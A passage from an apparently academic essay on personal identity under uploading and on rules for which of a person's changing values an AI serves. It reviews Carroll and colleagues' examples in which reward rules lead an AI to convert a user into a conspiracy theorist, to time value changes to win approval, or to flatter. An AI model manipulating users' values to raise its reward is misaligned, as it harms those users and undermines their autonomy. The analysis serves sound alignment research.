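Chalmers also gives an argument against the view he leans toward. Suppose a scanner reads Dave's brain without harming it and a computer runs the result, so that there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave while the original brain is alive, destroying that brain should not turn DigiDave into Dave. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave and leave a copy.

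One possible solution is the closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. Dave then survives as BioDave if BioDave exists, and otherwise as DigiDave. The drawback is that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to a different body.

Olson strengthens the objection with a story about two Wittgenstein societies that each own a scan of the philosopher's brain. The British society wants to question a replica, because it thinks the real Wittgenstein has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract visitors. Both would have to run the same program on the same kind of machine. If running it brings Wittgenstein back, the British cannot make a mere replica, and there is no longer a difference between a person and a copy of him.

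Some advocates of uploading reply that a person is a pattern, which can be in two places at once, as the novel *Moby-Dick* can. Olson answers that a pattern cannot change, but a person does, for example by falling asleep and waking up. When people move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square pattern itself does not change. If we say instead that a person is a particular thing that has a pattern, we still have to ask whether that thing can move to a computer.

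Olson thinks these puzzles are symptoms of a deeper problem, which is that uploading moves no matter from the brain to the machine. His objection depends on his claim that we are organisms or brains, which he supports mainly by appealing to how things appear, such as the fact that we see an animal when we look in a mirror. A defender of the psychological account can agree that Ruth sees an animal in the mirror but deny that being Ruth consists in being that animal. Gradual replacement largely avoids the puzzles, as Olson himself says, because it leaves no intact original beside the upload and no separate scan for the two societies to use.

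### Why any cut-off looks arbitrary

Dave's brain changes but his mind doesn't, so someone who thinks identity depends on psychological continuity can say he is still the same person. Suppose surgeons could change both, and consider a long series of possible operations on Ruth. In the first, they change nothing. In the second, they replace a few of her cells, and with them a few memories and tastes, using a retired admiral as the model. Each operation in the series replaces slightly more than the one before, until the last leaves nothing of Ruth's body or mind and produces a person modelled entirely on the admiral. Parfit called a range of cases like this the combined spectrum.

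Nearly everyone will say that Ruth survives the first operations and does not survive the last. If there is always a yes or no answer to whether she survives, somewhere in the row a few extra cells make the difference between her surviving and not. Nobody could find that place, because the patients on either side of it would be almost exactly alike and asking them would not help. Chalmers's reasoning about small steps, applied to this row, would prove that the admiral is Ruth.

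Weir gives an intermediate example, a "hemisphere upgrade" that replaces half of your brain with silicon. If identity consists in degrees of continuity, somebody has to decide how much continuity is enough, and the decision will be partly arbitrary, even though it may seem that either you or someone else must wake up afterwards. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended a psychological account of identity, admitted that his own cut-off was partly arbitrary. Parfit concluded that a partly arbitrary choice of words cannot settle anything as important as whether to fear an operation.

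This is a much stronger objection to a line that is supposed to mark a discovery than to one that people draw for a purpose. A voting age is useful even though nobody thinks that young people suddenly acquire judgement on their eighteenth birthday.

### Two successors, and Weir's dilemma

In Parfit's division case, surgeons separate the two halves of one brain and put each in a new body, where it works well. Weir's version uses two computers. If Ruth's mind is uploaded to only one, the psychological account counts the upload as Ruth. If the same data also go to the second, the uploads cannot both be Ruth, because they are not the same person, and neither has the better claim. The usual solution is a rule against branching, under which neither is Ruth and she has ceased to exist. But as Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" Under this rule, Ruth fails to survive because of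 the second upload, even though it did nothing to the first.

The rule has an even odder result when the scan leaves Ruth's body alive. Olson points out that the upload and the woman in the machine would then both be psychologically continuous with Ruth, so a painless scan would end her life and a new woman with her body would get up. If Martians were scanning you now, you could cease to exist and nobody would know. Parfit concluded that Ruth should not care about identity as such, because whatever makes one upload as good as ordinary survival is present in both when there are two.

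Weir turns this against transhumanism, the movement that hopes to extend and improve human life by technology. Its supporters want to become posthuman so that they can escape death and enjoy what comes after. If Parfit is right, that kind of concern for one's own future makes sense only if identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact, as it would be if people had indivisible souls. But the same supporters explain how uploading could work by saying that a person is just a pattern of memories and dispositions, which conflicts with the view of identity that would justify their wish to upload.

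The philosopher Ernest Sosa argues that people who value survival should still value it after learning that it is non-branching continuity. Someone who loves cubes and learns that they are solids with six square faces should love such solids, not give up on cubes. Weir replies that someone who prizes amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness may reasonably think less of it when he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. Which comparison fits depends on whether people's ordinary self-concern rests on a mistake about souls, and Weir and Sosa disagree about that. Sosa also has to accept that a second upload is as bad as death, because continuity then branches. Mark Johnston avoids this by allowing people to extend their self-concern to both successors in bizarre cases, but Weir points out that these are the cases transhumanists have in mind.

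Lewis tried to make identity and continuity coincide. On his theory, when a mind branches, there were always two people, who shared one body and one set of thoughts until the split, so both survive. Parfit replied with a case in which someone later destroys the second computer, which runs the second person. She dies, but someone continuous with her earlier self is still alive on the first computer. Wanting someone continuous with you to live on is therefore different from wanting to survive, and Lewis conceded the point.

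The other option is to believe in the deep fact and argue that uploading preserves it. Nick Bostrom and others have suggested that a superintelligence could work out which procedures preserve it. Weir answers that if facts about brains and minds do not determine who someone is, extra computing power will not help, and the machine would need data on the movements of souls. This is a serious problem for an AI that promises to describe every procedure truthfully, because it could tell Ruth how accurate the scan will be and what the upload will remember, but not whether she herself will wake up.

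Supporters of uploading can also stop claiming that the person survives and value psychological continuity for its own sake. Weir expects few people to want that, and says he would rather live on through children and philosophy articles. This is largely a matter of taste, since Ruth might care a great deal that whoever finishes her proof remembers starting it. Weir adds that anyone who does want continuity should prefer enhancements that change as little as possible. He does not note that, if psychological continuity is what counts, an accurate upload changes very little, and Ruth's most drastic request is the one to replace her ambitions.

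### Who keeps the flat

Suppose Ruth has the scan and survives it. Chalmers says it is natural to give Dave's possessions and friends to BioDave, because BioDave is Dave. If both successors have what matters in survival, that reason no longer holds, and Chalmers grants that this raises uncomfortable questions about whether they have the same rights. The rule against branching gives a worse answer, because it implies that Ruth's flat has lost its owner even though a woman with all of her memories still lives there.

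It seems better to divide the property by what each successor needs. The biological Ruth needs somewhere to live, which is a reason to give her the flat. The upload needs a computer to run on, and a share of the savings could pay for it. Ruth could also settle the division in writing before the scan, and both successors would then remember agreeing to it.

Promises divide differently, since the person who received the promise has a say. Copying should not cancel a promise, because anyone could then escape a debt by having a scan. If Ruth promised a neighbour that she would give evidence against the landlord, both her successors are bound until one of them has done it. If she promised to keep the neighbour's illness secret, both must keep it permanently, and one's silence does not release the other.

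The right to consent to further changes should stay with the mind that will undergo them. Once the upload and the woman in the flat have separated, the upload can ask the AI to remove its temper without her permission, and she can refuse the same procedure for herself. She cannot have the upload deleted just because she ordered it, and the upload cannot have her put to sleep just because it remembers being her. This holds whichever of the two is really Ruth. Sharing votes or resources among thousands of copies would be harder, because it would affect everyone else.

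### What people ordinarily judge

Philosophers since John Locke have tended to connect identity with memory. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) tested whether other people do too. In their first study, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has a brain transplant after an accident, and rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when the operation left Jim's mind unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he lost either his memories of his own life or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience.

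In the second study, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently remove one trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, personality 52, desires 40, memories 39 and perception 38. Scores varied widely between memories. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53, while forgetting how to ride a bicycle scored 20. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69, compared with 19 for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols infer that memory matters largely because of the relationships it supports.

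In two further studies, participants judged which traits would follow a soul into another body (318 people) or survive reincarnation (118 people). Moral traits came first in both, whether or not participants believed in souls. In the last study, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years. On average, they judged that becoming cruel had changed his "true self" by 71 per cent, and becoming forgetful by 47 per cent.

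A pill that stops someone being a jerk scored 64 per cent, the same as a pill that removes empathy, so moral improvement can count as a change of identity too. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of later research, reports that moral change in either direction affects people's judgements of identity more than memory loss does. It also reports that people with higher scores for psychopathy give morality less extra weight, or none. If these ratings carry over to Ruth, removing her temper may alter her more than improving her memory does. Losing the wish to be a doctor scored only 36 per cent, so many people might see her move from campaigning to mathematics as a modest change, unless they regard the campaign as part of her conscience.

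Imaginary pills are weak evidence about real people. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) later recruited 248 relatives and friends of patients with neurodegenerative disease through online support groups. 114 of the patients had Alzheimer's disease, and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and social restraint. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement and served as the comparison. Respondents rated the patient's symptoms and how much each of 64 traits had changed, and answered four questions about identity. One question asked whether the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average answer was 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The diseases did not differ significantly in how much they impaired daily life.

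The researchers then fitted a statistical model to compare how well the symptoms and the changes in character predicted perceived identity change. They used 30 of the 64 traits, the 15 most closely related to morality and the 15 least closely related to it. Moral change was by far the best predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73, where 0 means no relationship. Loss of language had a coefficient of 0.15, and amnesia had no measurable effect. Perceived identity change also accounted statistically for almost all of the link between moral change and a worsening relationship with the patient.

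The finding about morality looks solid because it holds within each of the two dementias separately. The finding about amnesia is less secure. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, its coefficient was 0.28 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but a group of 114 is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Volunteers also answered only once, so the study cannot establish that the patient's changed identity damaged the relationship rather than the reverse, although the links were weaker in a model that reversed the order.

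An AI can use judgements like these to predict how Ruth's friends are likely to react, and to identify which procedures deserve a warning that the people close to her may feel they have lost her. It can't use them to determine whether she has survived. A woman who says that her husband has become a different person is still married to him and still expects him to inherit from his mother. She may mean that he is terribly unlike the man he was. She is also judging somebody else, and Strohminger and Nichols acknowledge that morality may matter less when people judge their own identity.

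The same limit applies to Chalmers's prediction that once people have friends and relatives with silicon brains, they will find it faintly ridiculous to think the process killed anybody. He is probably right about what people would think, but Corabi and Schneider observe that people would react the same way to a replica they could not tell from the original.

### A theory of identity, or only a rule

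Perhaps a protective AI doesn't need a theory of personal identity. The law already transfers claims between parties that nobody considers identical. Heirs inherit a dead man's house subject to his debts, and a company remains bound by its contracts after every employee has left. An AI could follow a rule that assigns each kind of claim to one or more successors. The rule could give the flat to one successor and the duty of secrecy to both, and its cut-offs would only need to be sensible and announced in advance.

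Such a rule needs protection from the people it covers. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) argues that nobody can track a change to a self-modifying machine unless the change leaves some structure alone. Something similar applies to Ruth. If she can have the AI rewrite its test for recognising her successors, a later version of her could use the new test to exclude everyone else with a claim. The AI would have to keep the test fixed while it carried out the changes.

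A rule about claims doesn't help Ruth decide whether to have her brain destroyed. She wants to know whether she will live, and the AI doesn't know. If the bodily account is true, she would be dead, even though the rule would pass her savings to the upload. Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements disclose the dispute about identity as they would a medical risk, and they suggest counselling like the kind many American hospitals require before a genetic test. The AI could give Ruth the same information and tell her that Chalmers thinks gradual replacement is the safest way to upload. It should also tell her that Turner and Schneider provisionally advise against replacing brain tissue at all and prefer biological enhancement.

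Her other requests do not raise this question. She is the same woman after each of them on the bodily account, and also on the psychological account if the changes come gradually enough. Even if the mathematician is Ruth on both accounts, the AI still has to decide whether to keep helping the tenants she no longer cares about.

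## Rules for choosing between a person's earlier and later values

Ruth the campaigner would call a year spent on the proof a waste, and Ruth the mathematician would say the same about a year spent on the tenants. Each has her own reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by a person's values at a given time. Most methods for training an AI to do what people want assume that a person has one reward function that never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's successive reward functions an AI should serve.

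### A model in which values can change

The usual mathematical model of an AI that plans ahead is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and one reward function. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

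Carroll and colleagues put the person's mind into the model as well. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has a set of cognitive states, written θ, alongside the states of the world. A cognitive state covers everything in a person that affects how she rates what happens, so beliefs and moods count as well as values. An action can change both the world and the person, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

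where s and θ are the present states of the world and the person, a is the AI's action, and s′ and θ′ are the states that follow. Every cognitive state has its own reward function. A person can use it to rate any step, including steps that happen while she is in a different cognitive state, much as a sober man can have views about what he does when drunk.

In the paper's main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show a man, Bob, conspiracy material. If it does, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step; otherwise he holds his ordinary views. With his ordinary views, he rates a step with the material at −100 and a step without it at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates them at 100 and −100. The AI should never show him the material if it goes by his ordinary ratings, and always show it if it goes by his ratings as a conspiracy theorist, whatever he believes at the time. Carroll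 and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

Their "writer's curse", which they adapt from Parfit, is ambiguous in a different way. Bob approves of whichever life he is leading, but Derek always wants the other one. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates every step at −10.

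### A musician who could become a mathematician

Both patterns appear in a simpler example. Irene is a musician, and an AI can turn her into a mathematician for the next ten years. The AI makes the change at the start of those ten years or not at all, and without it she will remain a musician. The example has two versions, in which her earlier and later selves rate a year of each life differently.

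| | A year of music | A year of maths |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, earlier self | 5 | 2 |
| Case A, later self | 1 | 8 |
| Case B, earlier self | 5 | 6 |
| Case B, later self | 8 | 1 |

Whichever option the AI chooses, Irene will be glad of it in Case A, as Bob is, and will wish it had chosen the other in Case B, as Derek does.

R(t, θ) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. There are n steps, numbered from 0. The person is in state θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₙ at the end. Each of the eight rules specifies which θ goes into the formula or restricts what the AI may do.

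### Letting each self judge her own years

Under real-time reward, the self who lives through a step rates it, and the AI maximises

Σ R(t, θₜ)

The reasoning is that nobody else experiences that step. The old Irene still rates the first year, because the AI acts on her. In Case A, changing therefore scores 2 + 9 × 8 = 74, against 10 × 5 = 50 for staying. In Case B, changing scores 6 + 9 × 1 = 15, against 50. Both results look reasonable, but an AI with this rule would also convert Bob. Over three steps, conversion scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 30. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this rule, because each click records the user's taste at that moment.

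Which choice scores higher depends on the length of the plan. In Case A, making the change scores 2 over one year, against 5 for not making it. Over two years both choices score 10, and over three the change scores 18 against 15. Carroll's team prove a general version of this for problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than anything she could reach without it, the AI will always make the change when the plan is long enough. For someone who expects to live for centuries, the earlier self's objections would hardly affect the total.

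Real-time reward can lead an AI to act against the preferences of both selves. In another of the paper's examples, the earlier self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the later self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but the AI influences the person anyway because the later self rates both options higher.

One response is to give the AI a myopic reward, R(t, θₜ), which covers only the current step, so that it has no reason to change anyone now for the sake of later reward. In Case A, the AI leaves Irene alone because the first year of maths scores 2, compared with 5 without the change. In Case B, the first year scores 6 compared with 5, so the AI makes the change and commits her to nine years that she will rate at 1 each. Similarly, clickbait raises engagement now but makes users distrust the recommendations later. A myopic AI is also less useful, because most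 help takes time to produce benefits.

### Judging the whole period from one point of view

Final reward hands every step to the last self:

Σ R(t, θₙ)

The reason for the rule is that people often understand an experience better afterwards. In Case A, Irene would rate ten years of maths at 80 if she became a mathematician, and ten years of music at 50 if she stayed a musician. In Case B, the ratings would be 10 and 50.

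Like any system that aims at approval, the AI can raise its score by changing the person who gives it. With Bob, a single step is enough, since he rates his own conversion at 100 afterwards. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. Soothing her worries about her health may leave her more satisfied in the end than helping her eat well. Training language models on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this rule, and the researchers connect it with the flattery that such models often produce. The same problem affects a test for nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. The test counts a person's later approval in a nudge's favour, but as Pettigrew notes in later work on nudging, the person may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

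Final reward also looks worse if the AI can choose when the person's values change. In Case B, it could let Irene play music for nine years and turn her into a mathematician for the tenth. The mathematician would look back fondly on the music and give the decade 9 × 8 + 1 = 73, well above 50. Similarly, under the best policy for Derek by final reward, the AI keeps him writing until the last step and then stops, presumably so that the ambitious Derek returns in time to approve of the writing. Real-time reward has a milder version of the same flaw, since changing Irene in the last year of Case B would score 45 + 6 = 51.

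Initial reward goes to the other end and uses only the first self's values:

Σ R(t, θ₀)

Initial reward, which counts only a person's earlier values, can still give the AI a reason to tamper with later values even though it doesn't count them. The outcome that the first self wants can require a different mind, as Derek's ambition does. In Case A, the musician rates the change at 20 and staying as she is at 50, so the AI leaves her alone. In Case B, she rates the change at 60 against 50, so the AI turns her into a mathematician who would much rather be playing music. Initial reward also locks in Bob's values if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns them. The AI keeps feeding him conspiracy theories and pulls him back if he ever recovers.

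Privileged reward again relies on a single point of view, but the designer decides which:

Σ R(t, θₚ)

If the musician's values are privileged, the results are the same as under initial reward. If the mathematician's values are privileged, changing beats not changing by 80 to 10 in Case A and loses by 10 to 80 in Case B. Someone who knows which values are correct for a situation should use them, but the formula doesn't help identify them.

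### Comparing with a life without the AI

The last three rules take as their baseline what would happen if the AI did nothing. Natural shifts reward rates each step by the values that the person would probably have had by then without the AI:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(t, θ)

This rule avoids lock-in because people change anyway and the AI follows the change. Irene would have remained a musician, so the scores are the same as for initial reward, 20 against 50 and 60 against 50. Under this rule, the AI doesn't help anyone improve faster or further than they would have on their own. The rule also doesn't prevent influence, since the AI would still push Derek into poetry.

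Constrained real-time reward adds up the same ratings as real-time reward, but the AI may use only policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁ | policy) = P(θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁ | inaction)

In words, the person's values must develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This removes the AI's influence completely and rules out Irene's change in both cases. In most of the paper's examples, it leaves the AI with nothing to do. It would also rule out a good teacher or therapist, whose work is largely to change how people see things.

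ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, allows influence if every self accepts it. A policy qualifies if, for every θ that the person could reach,

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction)

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by that self's ratings. Among the qualifying policies, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any self without making another worse off. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think that staying stuck would be worst, as does the present Taylor, so the AI may encourage either career.

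Irene gets no such help from the rule. In Case A the musician objects, because she rates changing at 20 and staying at 50. In Case B the mathematician objects, because she rates them at 10 and 80. The researchers admit that the rule is very cautious and that doing nothing will often be the only policy that qualifies. The problem would be much worse with a superintelligence, because every self the AI could produce has a veto, and a more capable AI could produce more of them. It could probably turn Ruth into someone who would object to any change.

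| Rule | Case A: change against stay | AI's choice | Case B: change against stay | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 74 to 50 | Change | 15 to 50 | Stay |
| Final | 80 to 50 | Change | 10 to 50 | Stay |
| Initial | 20 to 50 | Stay | 60 to 50 | Change |
| Natural shifts | 20 to 50 | Stay | 60 to 50 | Change |
| Constrained real-time | Not allowed | Stay | Not allowed | Stay |
| Myopic (first year) | 2 to 5 | Stay | 6 to 5 | Change |
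| Privileged, musician's values | 20 to 50 | Stay | 60 to 50 | Change |
| Privileged, mathematician's values | 80 to 10 | Change | 10 to 80 | Stay |
| ParetoUD | Musician objects | Stay | Mathematician objects | Stay |

### Why Case A is harder than Case B

None of the rules favours the change in both cases. In Case B, leaving Irene alone seems right, at least if nobody has asked for anything, because the change would gain 10 points over the decade by the musician's ratings and lose 70 by the mathematician's. This judgement counts against the initial, natural shifts and myopic reward rules.

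Case A is harder because people's intuitions about it depend on the story. Carroll's team describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer considers nudging her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but when she is energised she wants the AI to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy material, yet many people who would protect Bob from his AI would let Diana's nudge her. If these people are right about both cases, no formula that uses only the ratings can give the right answer in both. It would also need to take into account whether the AI's influence was legitimate, which the model doesn't represent.

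Some of the results also depend on whether the two selves use the same scale. Suppose the later Irene is simply more effusive, and we halve her ratings in Case A to 0.5 for music and 4 for maths. She still rates maths eight times as high as music. But changing now scores 38 under real-time reward and 40 under final reward, so under both rules the AI would leave her as she is. Anyone who knew the AI was adding up ratings would also have a reason to exaggerate. Ordinary Bob could protect himself by rating the conspiracy material at −1,000,000, and his other self could exaggerate in return. ParetoUD's real advantage is that it avoids this, since it uses only which option each self prefers.

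### An idealised self as the standard

The best-known candidate for a privileged standard is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, it would do this for humanity as a whole and act on the wishes that converge. In LessWrong's example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His volition is still for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

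Carroll and colleagues treat the idea as a form of privileged reward and apply it to a single person. The idea would resolve many conflicts between earlier and later selves. If the musician rates maths at 2 only because she thinks it is long division, she would rate it higher if she were better informed, and the conflict in Case A might disappear.

They doubt anyone could use the standard in practice. Designers would have to correct for every bias in what people say and do, but earlier research shows that it is impossible in general to learn both someone's biases and her values from her behaviour alone. The alternative would be to put the person in an ideal state of mind and ask her, but Roderick Firth, one of the philosophers who described such a state, thought the ideal observer would have to be omniscient. A superintelligence might get much closer than present methods do, so this objection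 may weaken with time.

Even with a perfect forecast, the AI would still have to choose which version of a person to extrapolate from. The choice matters because the extrapolation depends on the people we wish we were, and Ruth the campaigner may wish she were braver, while Ruth the mathematician may wish that nothing but mathematics interested her. If both would grow into the same wise person, the AI could serve that person and ignore their disagreement, but nobody knows whether they would. Having the campaigner think for a thousand simulated years is also a large self-modification, and the AI would need to know which of the changes made her wiser and which only made her different. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes the related criticism that we have no theory of what enables a mind to become wise, and that Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't supply one.

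### Giving each self a weight

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew came to the subject because he spent more than ten years undecided about adopting a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change his values, and he couldn't tell which values he should use to decide. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) collects similar dilemmas. In one, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost interest in music and emotion and committed herself to particle physics. Friends now ask her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place. In another, Cheragh is in the same position as Irene in Case B. Writing her novel would raise her literary standards so much that the book would disappoint her, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

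His solution is to treat a person as a group of selves who have to make a joint decision. For each possible outcome, the decision-maker takes an average of how good it is by her past, present and future values:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here Uᵢ is the value of the outcome to the self at time i, and the weights α lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. She then chooses the option with the highest expected U. She needs to average only values, because she can use her present beliefs about the world. Pettigrew argues that all her selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if she relies on the best evidence she has now, but a future self could complain if she ignored that self's values.

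Suppose the earlier Irene has weight w, the later Irene has 1 − w, and both selves' ratings count whatever happens. In Case A the change wins if

2w + 8(1 − w) > 5w + 1(1 − w)

which is true when w is below 0.7. In Case B it wins if 6w + 1(1 − w) > 5w + 8(1 − w), which requires w to be above 0.875. With equal weights the AI would make the change in Case A and refuse it in Case B. This rule doesn't give any single self a veto, and it takes a heavy bias towards the present to produce the unhappy mathematician.

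Pettigrew's own formula differs slightly in averaging only over the selves who exist in the outcome being rated. If Irene never changes, there is no mathematician to rate her music at 1 or at 8, and staying is worth 5 a year in both cases. The change then wins in Case A when w is below 0.5 and in Case B when w is above 0.8. Equal weights now produce a tie in Case A. The result can therefore depend on whether we count the values of a self who would not exist in the outcome we are rating. An AI that can create many different successors would face that question all the time.

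The weights also need a justification. Pettigrew spends the second part of the book on them, including how much the past should count and how far a person may discount her future selves. Weighting each self by how long she lasts would let the AI decide the outcome by making one of them last longer. If the musician has one year and her successor has a thousand, the musician's weight is about 0.001 and her opinion has almost no effect. Giving all the authority to the self who is choosing would bring back initial reward. The rule also adds up numbers from different selves, so it works only if those numbers share a scale, a problem to which Pettigrew gives a separate chapter.

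Pettigrew also concedes that the verdict can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. "I adopt a child" and "I adopt a child who turns out to be introverted" can lead to different decisions if the parent's feelings about introverts will change. He recommends describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves will ever care about. This is hard even for a parent, and for a deep self-modification the AI would have to list distinctions that matter to the successor but that the original may be unable to understand. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning the values of possible future selves from other people who already have them. This could work for Irene, because there are plenty of mathematicians to ask, but not for the first mind of a new kind.

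### Limits on how values may move

Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply to Carroll's team in *Constructive Alignment*. They object that ParetoUD would often amount to doing nothing, and they think influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They sketch an AI that maximises its estimate of a person's well-being over the whole period while keeping certain measures of how it changes her within set limits. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity-forming commitments, and abstract values. One limit applies to the total conflict between these layers over time. Another applies to regret, meaning how strongly, by her final values, she would prefer a readily available alternative.

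The limit on regret handles Case B well. If Irene stays a musician, she regrets the maths by 60 − 50 = 10 points, and if she changes, she regrets the music by 80 − 10 = 70. Any limit between those figures allows her to stay a musician and forbids the change. In Case A there is no regret either way, so the test gives the same result for Bob and Diana. Kanwal and Tran also want influence to stay within bounds that prevent manipulation and distorted beliefs, and those requirements would have to distinguish the two.

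Kanwal and Tran's limit on inner conflict could backfire. Ruth's commitment to the tenants conflicts with her wish for quiet evenings and with her friendships, so removing it would make her layers of preference much more consistent. A person with a single overriding desire would have no inner conflict but very little agency. The AI would need a way to distinguish resolving a conflict from deleting one side of it. Kanwal and Tran describe their formalism as a starting point and leave open how large each limit should be.

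### When the person asks for the change

In the model of Carroll and colleagues, the person reacts to what the AI does. Bob, for example, never asks to become a conspiracy theorist. But Ruth asked for all of her changes, which affects the comparison in two ways.

Doing nothing is no longer neutral once Irene has asked for the change, because it means refusing her. Suppose she will go to a clinic if the AI declines. Her values will then become a mathematician's whether or not the AI helps, so this is now the natural course of events. Under natural shifts reward, the musician rates the first year and the mathematician rates the other nine. Maths beats music by 74 to 14 in Case A, and music beats maths by 77 to 15 in Case B, which reverses both results in the table. Constrained real-time reward would now forbid the AI to talk her out of the change, even in Case B, because that would alter the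 natural development of her values. Carroll's team acknowledge that it is hard to say what inaction means in practice, and a request makes it harder because the baseline then depends on who else is offering the procedure.

A request can also express a preference that the ratings leave out. The musician in Case A rates maths at 2 and music at 5, which doesn't explain why she asks for the change, but she might want to be someone who loves maths. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, has a similar wish. He values seriousness in everything and sees joking as a waste of time, yet he would like to value frivolity a little more. In the model of Carroll and colleagues, a reward function rates what happens at each step and can't directly rate a change from one set of values to another. They list this as a limitation and suggest that allowing such ratings may help to capture personal autonomy.

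Adding them to Irene's example changes the result. Suppose the musician gives 30 points or more to becoming a mathematician, on top of her ratings for the years themselves. In Case A, her total for the change rises from 20 to at least 50, and her total for staying is 50. The mathematician already preferred the change by 80 to 10. Neither self now objects, so even ParetoUD permits the change. Bob's conversion would pass the same test if he had wanted it badly enough beforehand. An AI that needed such wishes could try to create them, so a good deal depends on how the wish arose.

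No such bonus from the musician can make Case B unanimous, because the mathematician would still give her own decade 10 and the lost decade of music 80. She would stop objecting only if she too came to value having made the change, by at least 70 points. If the AI tells the musician all this and she still asks for the procedure, it can either let her choose a life that the mathematician would rather not live or overrule the only Irene who exists so far.

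## Whether an earlier self may bind a later one

Overruling a person looks more acceptable if she asked for it in advance. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and that the husband who wants the document revoked is only his later self. He eventually does lose them, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

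### What the Russian's wife owes him

Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Most people think this holds whatever the promise was about, and Parfit accepts this, provided that nothing clouds the recipient's judgement. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, the friend can refuse, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. But the Russian is thinking clearly, so his wife is still bound only if he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe this. Her promise would then be like a promise to a dead friend to help his children, from which nobody can release her.

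Parfit claims only that the wife's attitude is more plausible on his account of identity, in which psychological connections can weaken by degrees. Someone who thinks identity is all or nothing will say that her husband is still fully the man she married and can release her from her promise.

Parfit also notes that I can promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise you that I will help somebody else, but it is much less clear that I can promise on behalf of my own later selves, because people can bind only themselves. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this point against the example, arguing that if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young one has signed away an inheritance that belongs to someone else. Beck adds that the wife has probably changed a lot in twenty years too, so the promise may no longer bind her either. If both have changed only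 in part, she keeps some of her duty and he keeps some of his right to release her, and Beck sees no way to tell whether these cancel out.

Parfit's partial answer is that a later self might inherit commitments, as some people think children inherit their parents'. This is plausible for land, which often passes to heirs with conditions attached, but much less so for instructions about the heir's own mind.

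Suppose Ruth had asked for her love of mathematics as a five-year experiment and told the AI to restore her old ambitions at the end, whatever her successor said. When the time comes, the mathematician is halfway through the proof and refuses. If she is the same person as the campaigner, she can withdraw an instruction she gave herself. If she isn't, the campaigner has told the AI to alter someone else's mind. People have most reason to bind a successor who will be very unlike them, but they also have the weakest claim over that successor. An AI that followed the initial reward rule would ignore this difficulty and consult only the campaigner's ratings.

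### Dementia, and successors who are more capable

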